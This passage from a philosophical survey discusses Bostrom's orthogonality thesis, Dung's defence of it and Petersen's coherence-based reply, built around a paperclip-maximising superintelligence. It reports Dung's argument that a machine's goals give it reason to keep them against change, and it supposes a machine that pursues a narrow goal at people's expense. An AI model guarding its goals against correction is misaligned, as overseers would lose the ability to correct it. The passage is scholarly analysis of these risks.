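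Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs can't move us to act without a desire, but Bostrom says it could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might motivate a machine somewhat and still be outweighed by a stronger desire. An intelligent machine might also never acquire such beliefs. Even if anyone who fully understood a moral fact had to act on it, a machine could be excellent at planning and lack the ability to understand moral facts. This last possibility is also a reason to doubt that capable minds will converge on moral truths, since a mind could be extremely capable in Bostrom's sense and miss them altogether.

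Clarke-Doane (2020) goes further and argues in *Realism, Objectivity, and Evaluation* that even the facts about what is right or good do not settle what to do. If he is right, two minds could accept all the same moral truths and still face an open question about how to act.

*Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) defends the orthogonality thesis against two ideas about how intelligence might guarantee good goals. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, and the second is that there are moral facts that motivate anyone who recognises them. Dung argues that a machine's goals usually give it a reason to keep them, however good it is at moral judgment, just as someone who wants his football team to win has a reason to avoid a change of heart that might lead him to join the other side.

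Petersen replies that a machine with complicated goals can't just keep the ones it starts with, because nobody can spell them out in advance. Suppose its makers want as many paperclips as possible. Do staples count? Do paperclips count if they are too flimsy to hold paper, or if there is no paper left to hold? The machine has to work out these details, and it can't do so by consulting a further goal, because the further goal would then be its real one. Petersen thinks it must look for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.

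He argues that this search for coherence would lead the machine to consider people's goals. A coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Since software is easy to copy and modify, the machine would see no sharp line between its future self and a successor, or between itself and the people whose plans it carries on. It would therefore consider its designers' goals and, by similar reasoning, everyone else's. He concludes that it would make paperclips people can use, and so would have to leave people alive to use them.

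Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from a machine knowing what its designers wanted to the machine wanting it too. A daughter can understand exactly what her parents hoped for and choose something else. Petersen also cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who tries to maximise suffering, and to avoid that result he has to add the premise that the lines between selves are blurred. If value pluralists are right, there may also be no single best way to fit everyone's goals together, so two coherent machines could reach different conclusions.

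Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. His argument also doesn't cover goals simple enough to state in full. He concedes that we would still be in serious trouble if someone could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, and a machine could become superintelligent with the sole goal of making as many of these as possible.
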